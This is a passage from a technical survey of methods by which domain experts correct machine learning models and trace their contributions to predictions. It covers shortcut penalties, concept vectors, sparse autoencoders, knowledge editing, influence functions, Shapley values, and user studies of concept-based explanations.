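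Hong and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. In linear models, the penalties removed a shortcut that was correlated only with the named concepts. They failed when the shortcut was correlated with legitimate unnamed features, and some penalties increased the model's dependence on it. In a network with several layers, the penalties failed even in the first case. On a dataset of sentence pairs where negation words such as "not" predicted the answer, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also reduced accuracy.

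Only one penalty worked. It varies with an estimate of each feature's causal effect on the outcome, and penalizes features more heavily when that effect is small. In the artificial tests, the researchers supplied an estimate that was almost zero for the shortcut, which is close to telling the model which feature to ignore. In real use, the estimate would have to come from a domain expert's knowledge.

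### Showing the right evidence instead

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that experts can more easily point to the right evidence than list all the wrong evidence. The list may never be complete, because the network can learn to rely on other wrong evidence. For example, to help a network tell apart two blue bird species that differ mainly in beak size, a birdwatcher would mark the beak.

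Adding a penalty to the loss can cause a problem. The gradients for the labels and the explanation can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the network learns slowly or settles on a poor compromise. One method instead alternates between the two goals. The first step trains the whole network on the labels as usual. The second gives the network a copy of the image showing only the marked region, then adjusts a single added layer so that the internal features of the full image become more like those of the copy.

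Tao and Shokri trained the networks on cartoon foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones. To find out what the networks had learned, they then tested them on triangles and circles alone. After 50 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone got 59% right, those trained with the gradient penalty 62%, and those trained with the alternating method 77%. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 85%, 82% and 92%. The alternating method also made training more predictable. Ten networks trained with it on the same 50 drawings agreed on 93% of new cases, compared with 56% for networks trained on labels alone.

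The alternating method did not always beat ordinary training. With 1,000 drawings, of which only a tenth were foxes, it scored 82.5% and ordinary training scored 83.4%. Two of the three datasets consist of simple drawings, and the third contains photographs of only two bird species. The training sets were also far smaller than the digit dataset on which the gradient penalty had succeeded, which may partly explain why the penalty did so poorly here.

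Tao and Shokri also object to all penalties on known shortcuts because a developer who knows the shortcut could remove it from the images and train on clean data. That would be sensible for a side marker in the corner of an X-ray, but it is harder when the evidence is spread over the whole image. In the study by Viviano and colleagues, the closest equivalent to removing the shortcut was training on scrambled backgrounds, which reduced the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to chance when there was no shortcut to remove.

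### Removing a direction

Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, and the developer may have only the finished model. An expert can instead look for the unwanted evidence in the network's internal values. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to search these values for a named concept. An expert collects examples that show the concept and others that don't. A program records the values of one layer for each example and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The concept vector is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. Moving a case's internal values slightly along this vector shows whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

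In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, this test showed that a type of small bleed associated with moderate disease also made the network more likely to assign the mild grade. An eye specialist who saw the result wanted the network to give that sign less importance, but the test offered no way to make that change.

A developer can act on it by subtracting the concept from the internal values. If *h* is the list of values and *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, then

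h′ = h − (h · v) v

has nothing left in that direction. The trouble is superposition, because other features may overlap with the one removed. Suppose fluid has the direction (1, 0) and a side marker has the direction (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray with fluid and no marker has h = (1, 0). Removing the marker direction gives (0.64, −0.48), so the fluid reading drops from 1 to 0.64 although the image never contained a marker. Beckh and colleagues describe a layer called concept whitening that reduces this problem by training the network to place chosen concepts along separate axes, but it requires changing the network and training it further.

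### Switching off features in a profession classifier

A concept vector requires the expert to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of features that people can then read. An autoencoder is a small network that turns a layer's values *h* into a much longer list *f* and then rebuilds *h* from it:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fⱼ. The second term keeps most entries in *f* at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. An analyst names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and can switch it off by setting its entry in *f* to zero, which subtracts its direction from *h*.

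Marks, Rager and colleagues used this method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to correct a classifier that judged from short biographies whether a person was a nurse or a professor. The classifier used the internal values of a small language model. In the classifier's training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. On a balanced set of biographies, it got the profession right only 62% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

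The researchers identified 67 autoencoder features that substantially affected the classifier and read the text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, mostly because those features responded to signs of gender, and switched them off.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% | 24% |
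| 55 features switched off | 89% | 54% | 76% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the same biased data | 93% | 52% | 89% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% |

Switching off random features had almost no effect, so the result depended on people's judgements about which features to switch off. The correction also worked without biographies of male nurses or female professors, which a developer might not have. This experiment is the clearest demonstration that people can correct an opaque model by interpreting its features. But the researchers made the judgements themselves, they knew that the data were biased, and gender is easy to recognise in a biography. A radiologist would find it harder to judge features of X-ray texture.

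Later tests have been less favourable to sparse autoencoders. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting named concepts in language models and of steering the models' output towards them. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. One of the best detection methods subtracted the model's average internal values for texts without the concept from its average values for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 classification datasets, including cases with few or noisy labels, where a short list of readable features ought to help. Adding them to a set of standard classifiers did not consistently improve results.

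*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether the features these autoencoders find are the ones the network itself uses. On artificial data with known features, the autoencoders rebuilt 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests of readability and editing. A feature can therefore have a sensible name and a measurable effect even if the network doesn't use it as a unit of computation.

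These comparisons mostly concern concepts that somebody had already named, so an expert can collect examples of them and use a method that requires fewer resources. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. The profession classifier is a mixed case, because the researchers knew about the bias but did not have to say in advance which words revealed gender.

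### Rewriting a stored fact

Sometimes an expert wants to change a single fact in a language model. For instance, a hospital might change its first-choice antibiotic for pneumonia from amoxicillin to doxycycline and want the model to recommend the new drug. Knowledge-editing methods try to change that fact directly in the model's weights.

ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats part of one layer as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject, the layer receives a list of numbers *k*, called the key, and multiplies it by a weight matrix *W* to get a value *v*, which later layers use to produce the answer. ROME searches for a new value v* that makes the model give the desired answer for the key k*. It then changes the matrix to

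W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

where *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, and the term with *C* keeps the average change for other keys small.

Even a small overlap between keys lets an edit affect other subjects. If *C* is left out for simplicity, another subject with key *k* receives the fraction (k* · k) / (k* · k*) of the intended change. If this fraction is 0.3 for ear infection when the pneumonia entry is edited, the value for ear infection moves 30% as far, which may or may not be enough to change the recommended drug. Many edits can together do damage even when each has little effect on other facts. If 1,000 edits of equal size each shift the same unrelated fact by 3% of their intended change, in unrelated directions, the total shift is about 0.03 × √1000 = 0.95, nearly as large as a deliberate edit.

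Later methods are designed to limit this spillover. MEMIT spreads thousands of edits across several layers, and AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a sample of existing keys unaffected.

An edit can also change too little. A model edited to recommend doxycycline should also consider the patient's age, because doxycycline is a tetracycline, and MYCIN barred that group for children under eight. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such consequences with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The methods that changed the weights often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

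Even the target behaviour may change less often than early reports suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that edits succeeded in 38.5% of realistic question-answering tests, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. The main reason was that the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words of the answer as it produced each next word, and stopped it at the correct length. A hospital's model would have to produce the whole answer by itself. When the researchers applied edits one after another, as a hospital updating its guidelines would, the methods broke down within 1,000 edits.

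A successful edit is also weak evidence about where a model keeps a fact. Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by damaging the model's internal values and then finding the layers where restoring them brought the answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that this procedure is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored.

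For the antibiotic guideline, a hospital could therefore start by putting the new text in the prompt, then use the same questions to compare any edit to the model's weights with that approach. Undoing an edit is harder than deleting text from a prompt, because the hospital needs a saved copy of the old weights or of the change itself. If other edits followed, it would also have to test the model again.

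## How can an expert's contribution be traced to a prediction?

Developers can usually remove an expert's label or training rule only by retraining the model, so the direct way to trace its effect is to compare predictions from models trained with and without it.

### Retraining without the contribution

Two training runs on identical data can produce different predictions for the same patient, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their kidney networks. A developer therefore needs several pairs of runs, with the same random seed within each pair. In the hypothetical example below, the contribution is a radiologist's set of labels, and the prediction is one patient's probability of pneumonia.

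| Seed | With the labels | Without the labels | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 55% | +7 |
| 2 | 48% | 44% | +4 |
| 3 | 71% | 61% | +10 |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| 5 | 64% | 55% | +9 |
| Average | 60% | 53% | +7 |

The labels raise the probability by 7 points on average, with a standard error of about 1.1 points (the typical error from having only five pairs). Without the pairing, the average would be the same, but the standard error would be about 4.9 points because the predictions vary between seeds. A developer who trained only two models, one with the labels on seed 2 and one without them on seed 3, would conclude that the labels lowered the probability by 13 points.

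Sharing a seed may help less in a deep network. Removing cases changes which of the remaining cases the program processes together, so two runs can end up with different weights even if they start with the same ones. To see if pairing helped, developers can check whether the differences between paired runs vary less than the predictions do.

A prediction can also change simply because there is less training data. To control for this, *Attributing Cohen's d* (Snel and Schulz, 2026) compares each targeted removal with a random removal of the same size. The models it studies predict a person's age from blood measurements or brain scans. Developers train such a model on healthy people, then treat a patient as at risk of disease if their predicted age is well above their real age. Experts exclude people with recorded diagnoses from the training data, but people with undiagnosed illness can remain.

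Snel and Schulz ranked the people in a training set of 40,000 by how much removing each one should improve the model's separation of patients from matched healthy people. They retrained the model without the top 10%. For type 2 diabetes, the separation rose from 0.60 to 1.44 standard deviations, while random removal left it at 0.60. They repeated this with ten seeds, which also changed who was included. In the multiple sclerosis test, which had only 84 patients, the separation had a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, but the difference between targeted and random removal varied by only 0.03.

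Retraining requires few assumptions but a lot of computation. Testing 2,500 labels one at a time with five seeds requires 12,500 runs that each leave out one label, plus five runs with all the labels that every comparison can share.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how removing a training case would change a model's predictions, without retraining it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

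Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over *n* cases:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of L is zero. Each case still pulls the weights in some direction, but the pulls cancel. Now let case *i* count slightly more, by adding ε times its loss to the average. The minimum moves from θ to θ + Δ, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

∇L(θ + Δ) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ + Δ) = 0

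If the move is small, the first term is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, and the gradient for case *i* hardly changes. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Removing the case means setting ε to −1/n. To turn the change in the weights into a change in a prediction *f*, the program multiplies it by the gradient of *f*:

*f* without case *i* − *f* with case *i* ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The traced effect of the case is this number with its sign reversed.

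The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves by recording how fast each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes. Counting one case more heavily barely moves the minimum if the loss rises steeply around it, but moves it a long way if the loss is nearly flat there.

A regression with 46 weights has a Hessian with 2,116 entries, which a laptop can handle easily. The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights, such as Steerling-8B, has 64 quintillion entries, so programs have to approximate it.

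### A line through three points

A line through the origin, y = θx, has a single weight, so its influence function is easy to check by hand. Suppose the training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and an expert supplied the last one. With half the squared error as the loss, the best slope is

θ = Σxy / Σx² = 23 / 14 = 1.64

Without the expert's point, it is 5 / 5 = 1.00.

The influence function is meant to predict this change without refitting the line. The gradient of the loss for the expert's point is −3 × (6 − 3 × 1.64) = −3.21, and the Hessian is the average of x², which is 14/3. The predicted change is ⅓ × (3/14) × (−3.21) = −0.23, giving a slope of 1.41. At x = 2, the expert's point raises the line's prediction from 2.00 to 3.29, an effect of +1.29, but the influence function gives an estimate of only +0.46.

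| Point removed | Slope after refitting | Slope predicted by the influence function | Leverage of the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 7% |
| (2, 2) | 1.90 | 1.83 | 29% |
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 64% |

The formula uses the curvature from all three points, 14, although removing the expert's point leaves only 5. For a line fitted this way, dividing the predicted change by 1 minus the point's leverage (its share of Σx²) gives the exact change: −0.23 / 0.36 = −0.64. Deep networks have no such exact correction.

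The error shrinks when each case is one of many. In an ordinary linear regression, the average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of cases, which is one third for the line. Snel and Schulz's blood models had 251 inputs and 40,000 training cases, so the average was below 1%. Because the models were linear, Snel and Schulz could also compute the exact effect of removing each person. The exact and estimated rankings agreed on 98.9% to 99.8% of the people in the top 10%.

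Experts' contributions may be harder to trace than these figures suggest. A specialist often adds labels for rare cases that the training data barely cover, and such cases can have high leverage. When they do, the influence function is likely to understate the specialist's contribution.

An expert still needed to review the people whom Snel and Schulz's method flagged. In the diabetes test, they had slightly higher levels of a standard blood-sugar marker that the model never received, which suggests that some had undiagnosed diabetes. In the kidney disease test, the largest difference the researchers found was in ethnicity. Removing those people without that review could make the training data less representative.

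### Networks that are not at a minimum

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. It cites a 2022 finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that the standard fixes move the estimate away from the effect of removing a case and retraining.

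One such repair is damping, which adds a positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian so that a program can invert it. The extra curvature keeps the weights closer to their current values. In the line example, adding 1 to the Hessian changes the predicted slope from 1.41 to 1.45, further from the true value of 1.00.

Other methods follow the training steps instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. The earlier network with two weights, y = w₂ × w₁ × x, took only two training steps, so the usual derivation does not apply. A program can instead calculate how a small change in the strength of the first expert's label would affect the final output through both steps. The estimated effect is +0.194 if the second expert's label is 0 (the true effect is +0.206) and +0.303 if it is 3 (the true effect is +0.315).

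MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, belongs to this family. Sindlinger and colleagues consider such methods promising for predicting the results of retraining, but did not test them because they are hard to scale to many predictions.

Methods based on the Hessian now run on very large models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied one to a language model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples. The method stores a compressed gradient for every example, so it can trace a new output without recomputing all the gradients. However, the comparison with retrained models that guided the design used GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights, so it does not show how accurate the method is on the larger model.

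### Tracing a labelling function

An ordinary influence function estimates the effect of a training case, but the case's label may combine votes from several experts' rules. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, separate those votes. They split the loss into one term for each combination of case, labelling function and class. Suppose a program labels patients by majority vote, and one rule votes for pneumonia while two vote against. The loss for this patient is then

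⅓ × loss for "pneumonia" + ⅓ × loss for "no pneumonia" + ⅓ × loss for "no pneumonia"

Each term belongs to one rule and has its own gradient, so the influence formula can estimate that term's effect on a prediction. Adding up the effects of a rule's terms over all cases and classes estimates how the prediction would change if the expert withdrew the rule.

Suppose the training data consist of four patients who look identical to the network, and the rules for consolidation, antibiotics and fever each vote on every patient. Six of the 12 votes are for pneumonia, so the network predicts 50% for all four patients. Each vote for pneumonia pulls the log-odds up by ⅓ × 0.5 = ⅙, and each vote against pulls them down by the same amount. The consolidation rule casts three votes for and one against, so its net pull is ⅓. The total curvature is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Removing the rule should therefore lower the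 log-odds by about ⅓ ÷ 1 = 0.33, which reduces the prediction to 41.7%.

| Rule | Votes for pneumonia | Estimated prediction without the rule | Actual prediction without it | Traced effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 3 of 4 | 41.7% | 37.5% | +12.5 |
| Antibiotics | 2 of 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Fever | 1 of 4 | 58.3% | 62.5% | −12.5 |

The estimates are too small because each rule supplies a third of all the votes, which gives it high leverage. They also add up to zero on the log-odds scale rather than to the prediction, because all the pulls cancel at the minimum. A rule's score is therefore its pull relative to the other rules, so the zero for the antibiotics rule doesn't mean the network ignored its votes.

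Splitting the loss works only if the votes are added. Snorkel's label model multiplies the odds instead, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an additive formula that gives nearly the same labels.

They tested the method on 13 datasets of tables, text and images. One test measured how well a method ranked wrong votes above correct ones, with 1 as a perfect score. With majority voting, the best version of their method averaged 0.88, while simply comparing cases with similar labelled ones averaged 0.64. With Snorkel's label model, the best version averaged 0.76. In another test, they removed the terms that seemed harmful and retrained the model. With majority voting, this reduced the average test loss from 0.78 to 0.51, whereas removing whole training cases reduced it only to 0.66.

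These results support splitting the loss by rule, but they are limited evidence that experts' rules can be traced in deep networks. In the main tests, a logistic regression learned from the votes, with features from an existing network for text and images. On nine of the datasets, programs rather than experts produced the labelling functions. Finding wrong votes and reducing the average loss also don't directly measure a rule's effect on a single prediction.

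One example concerns a single prediction, in which the model classified a photograph of a dog as a golf club. The same training image had the highest influence under two different methods of combining votes, but the most influential labelling function was trained on paintings under one method and on clip art under the other. A developer can use the scores to find a labelling function that may have caused the error, then retrain without it to see whether the model recognises the dog.

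The same approach works for a physician's preference judgements. If a reward model gives the physician's choice, answer A, a probability *p*, the gradient of the loss for that judgement is −(1 − p) × (∇r_A − ∇r_B). In the earlier example *p* was 69%, so the gradient is −0.31 times the difference in parentheses. Had the physician preferred B, it would have been 0.69 times that difference, in the opposite direction. This traces the judgement only as far as the reward model's scores. The judgement's effect on the language model's answer also depends on the later training that uses those scores.

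### Do influence scores find the right data?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the training data from which a language model learned something. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same collection without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They looked only at items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. If influence scores are reliable, the removed sentences should rank highly for those items.

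On average, the removed sentences had higher scores than the rest, but the top ten were often other sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did with models trained on Wikipedia. Keyword search did worse than the best influence method on facts in this test, though it improved when the researchers ranked sentences only by their relation to the correct answer.

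A method can score low here even if the sentences it picks did influence the model. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to use "himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences under one method mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, and those sentences may still have affected the answer. Removing the sentences about each fact also had a fairly small effect overall, lowering accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covers well. The models were small and the researchers used a single seed, so some of the differences between the full and filtered models may be noise.

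In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by teaching a language model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, that it could have learned only from the documents they supplied. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had only one, but recovered fewer than 10% of the documents when each fact had 50 with different wording. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search still worked well, partly because the invented facts contained unusual names.

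Organisations repeat important knowledge across documents, which can make an expert's contribution hard to trace. A hospital's pneumonia guideline may appear in its manual, training slides and hundreds of patient letters. Each copy's influence can be hard to detect even if the guideline as a whole strongly affects the model.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. The usual loss for a word with predicted probability *p* has a gradient proportional to 1 − p. A key word that the model already predicts with 99% probability therefore gets only a fiftieth of the weight it would get at 50%, so the words that state a well-learned fact can contribute almost nothing to the document's score. They removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found, depending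 on the method.

They also checked part of this improvement by retraining. On an existing collection of facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8%. When TRAK used the changed loss, removing its highest-ranked documents reduced accuracy by 40%. These results are averages over eight retraining seeds and are stronger evidence than a list of plausible documents.

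A developer tracing an expert's contribution usually knows which labels or documents the expert supplied and only needs to estimate the size and direction of their effect. Tests of whether a method can find an unknown source in a large collection don't directly measure how accurately it estimates that effect.

### Do the scores predict what a change will do?

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on influence scores has the expected effect. They measured how often four language models, with one to seven billion parameters, declined to answer questions with no reliable answer. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage declining and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight and retrained the model, keeping the training data in the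 same order.

The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Neither deleting the examples nor doubling their weight reliably worked better than doing the same to random examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. Replacing them with answers that declined to respond made the models decline more often, and replacing them with definite responses made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they poorly predicted the effect of deleting them. Those predictions may have been poor because the formula covers only very small changes in how much an example counts, or because the remaining examples teach the same behaviour.

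Removing a label and replacing it have different effects on a model. If a radiologist changes "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia", comparing the corrected model with one that never had the label measures only part of the effect. To measure all of it, the developer should also train a version with the old label.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training examples affect a concept inside the model instead of the model's output. The formula is the same, except that *f* is the strength of the concept's direction in one layer. A radiologist could use this method to estimate which X-rays affected the network's response to fluid, separately from everything else that affects the diagnosis.

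In their main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They ranked the examples using a direction associated with "evil" answers, then retrained the models without the highest-ranked ones. This reduced evil answers more effectively than ordinary influence functions did, in about the same time (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161). Measuring only how strongly each example activated the direction took 57 seconds. This often worked nearly as well, but it sometimes failed completely, as when the harmful examples were incorrect solutions to maths problems.

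The results were less clear on a real collection of conversations, where the simplest method did best. Training on the 5% of the data that this method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all the data, and an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3 out of 100. That difference is small on a 100-point scale, and another language model assigned the evil scores.

### Sharing credit among pieces of knowledge

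When several experts contribute to a model, a hospital may want to know how much each of them contributed to the result. To measure this, Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, apply Shapley values to pieces of knowledge instead of a model's inputs. For three pieces of knowledge, they trained a network for each of the eight possible combinations.

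The network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It also used three pieces of knowledge, applied as penalties on the unlabelled images. The first was that each image shows exactly one digit. The other two were whether each image's digit was between 0 and 3, and whether it was between 0 and 6. Accuracy rose from 83.7% with none of these pieces to 97.8% with all three. The accuracies for the eight combinations of pieces give the following values, in percentage points.

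| Knowledge | Gain when used alone | Gain when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per image | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Whether the digit is 0 to 3 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Whether the digit is 0 to 6 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Total | 24.9 | 5.1 | 14.0 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the total improvement. Because the pieces overlap, the gains from using each piece alone add up to more than the total, and the gains from adding each piece last add up to less.

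A contributor's value can also change when someone else's contribution changes. Yang and Ren made the 0-to-6 information wrong for 10% of the unlabelled images, which reduced its Shapley value from 8.0 to 6.7. The value of the unchanged 0-to-3 information rose from 4.4 to 4.7. An increase that small could be partly due to the random seed, but the direction makes sense, since poorer information from one source leaves more for another to add.

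The experiment overstates what an expert could provide from a few general rules, because someone must look at every image and give a partial answer to supply the 0-to-3 information. Yang and Ren also measure accuracy over the whole test set instead of the effect on one prediction. A developer can measure that effect with the same trained models by replacing accuracy with the predicted probability for the patient in question.

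The number of training runs is the bigger obstacle. The project on drug side effects had 33 labelling functions, which form about 8.6 billion combinations. Yang and Ren suggest sampling random orders of the functions instead of testing every combination, but each order still takes up to 33 training runs, and more if the developer wants several seeds.

### Effects that cannot be divided

A Shapley value always assigns each contributor a share, even if the effect has no natural division. Suppose two experts each supply a rule, and a model gives a patient a 30% probability of pneumonia with neither rule and 70% with both. The table shows three ways this could happen.

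| How the rules combine | First rule only | Second rule only | Both rules | Effect of removing one rule (percentage points) | Shapley value of each (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 |
| Each adds separately | 50% | 50% | 70% | −20 | 20 |
| Both are necessary | 30% | 30% | 70% | −40 | 20 |

If either rule is enough on its own, removing one at a time suggests that neither expert affected the prediction, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. If both rules are necessary, removing either one lowers the prediction by 40 points, so adding the two effects gives 80 points, twice the actual change. The Shapley values are the same in all three situations, so a hospital that reported only those values would hide which situation applied.

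Influence functions usually score a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that this ignores interactions and can count near-duplicates more than once. They score a group by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it. If two radiologists label almost identical X-rays, the second X-ray adds little to the group's score. But the score doesn't show whether the labels raised or lowered the prediction, and the labels affect the score only through the trained network. The method is therefore better suited to finding informative cases than to tracing the effect of what an expert said about them.

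To test two contributions, a developer can train models with neither, with each alone and with both, using several seeds, and report the average prediction for each of the four cases. If there are dozens of rules, the developer can group those that use the same evidence, such as all the rules about fever, and remove each group as a whole. Suppose two experts each contribute a rule, and a prediction rises from 30% to 70% with either rule or with both. Their joint effect is 40 points, but further training runs can't determine how much of it belongs to each expert.

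## Do people who see explanations catch and correct more errors?

Developers can trace the effect of a correction exactly even if the expert was wrong, and they have nothing to trace if nobody notices the error. Studies that simulate corrections assume how often the expert is right, so only experiments with people can show how often they notice a model's mistakes and what they do about them.

### Emails and sparrows

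Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models with 705 lay people recruited online. 363 of them judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four levels of support. At the highest level, participants saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. They could change any of these and see whether the model's answer changed.

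| What participants saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Anyone who always copied the model's answer would have scored 80%. In both tasks, people who saw the concepts were significantly more accurate than unaided people, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer. The last two rows differ only in whether people could correct the concepts, and being able to correct them added at most about one percentage point.

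With the sparrows, the gain came from birds the model classified correctly, on which people scored 74% without the model and 89% with concepts they could change. On the birds the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts scored 60%, while unaided people scored roughly 70%, judging from the published averages. That difference was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two such birds. The email results are more encouraging because, when the model was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

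### The third who never made a correction

Of the participants who could change concepts, 36% in the email task and 35% in the sparrow task never did. Participants changed concepts the model had got wrong at a higher rate than those it had got right. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 participants in the sparrow task who never changed a concept, the remaining 56 were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

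Random assignment makes the four full groups comparable, but these 56 people selected themselves. They may have been more careful than average, while the comparison group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not raise accuracy on emails, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But careful people may gain more from looking closely at an unfamiliar bird than from rereading a familiar kind of email. A better test would require a randomly chosen half of the participants to check every concept.

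Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually use them. Their experiments can't separate the effects of difficulty and ease of identification, because the sparrow task was less familiar and also had clearer concepts. They also chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand, which a hospital could not do for every scan.

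### Dermatologists

Experts might make better use of concepts than lay people, but the evidence is limited. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of the photographs correctly. All 12 participants could adjust the model's concepts with sliders, and half also saw heatmaps.

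Seven of the 12 dermatologists changed at least one concept. These seven were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who changed nothing. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's diagnoses more accurate, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that the model weighed the concepts differently from the dermatologists.

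Experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they changed a concept and in 82% of the other cases. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts brought the experts' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But the experts may equally have changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

Bogani and colleagues point out that the experiment had no condition in which dermatologists worked without the model, saw only its diagnosis, or saw concepts they could not change. It therefore can't show whether seeing the concepts, or being able to change them, helped.

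Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play the card game Blackjack with advice from a model. This experiment did include groups without explanations. With an accurate model, people who saw its concepts chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Letting people change the concepts brought no significant further gain, but with only 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

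### Heatmaps for experts

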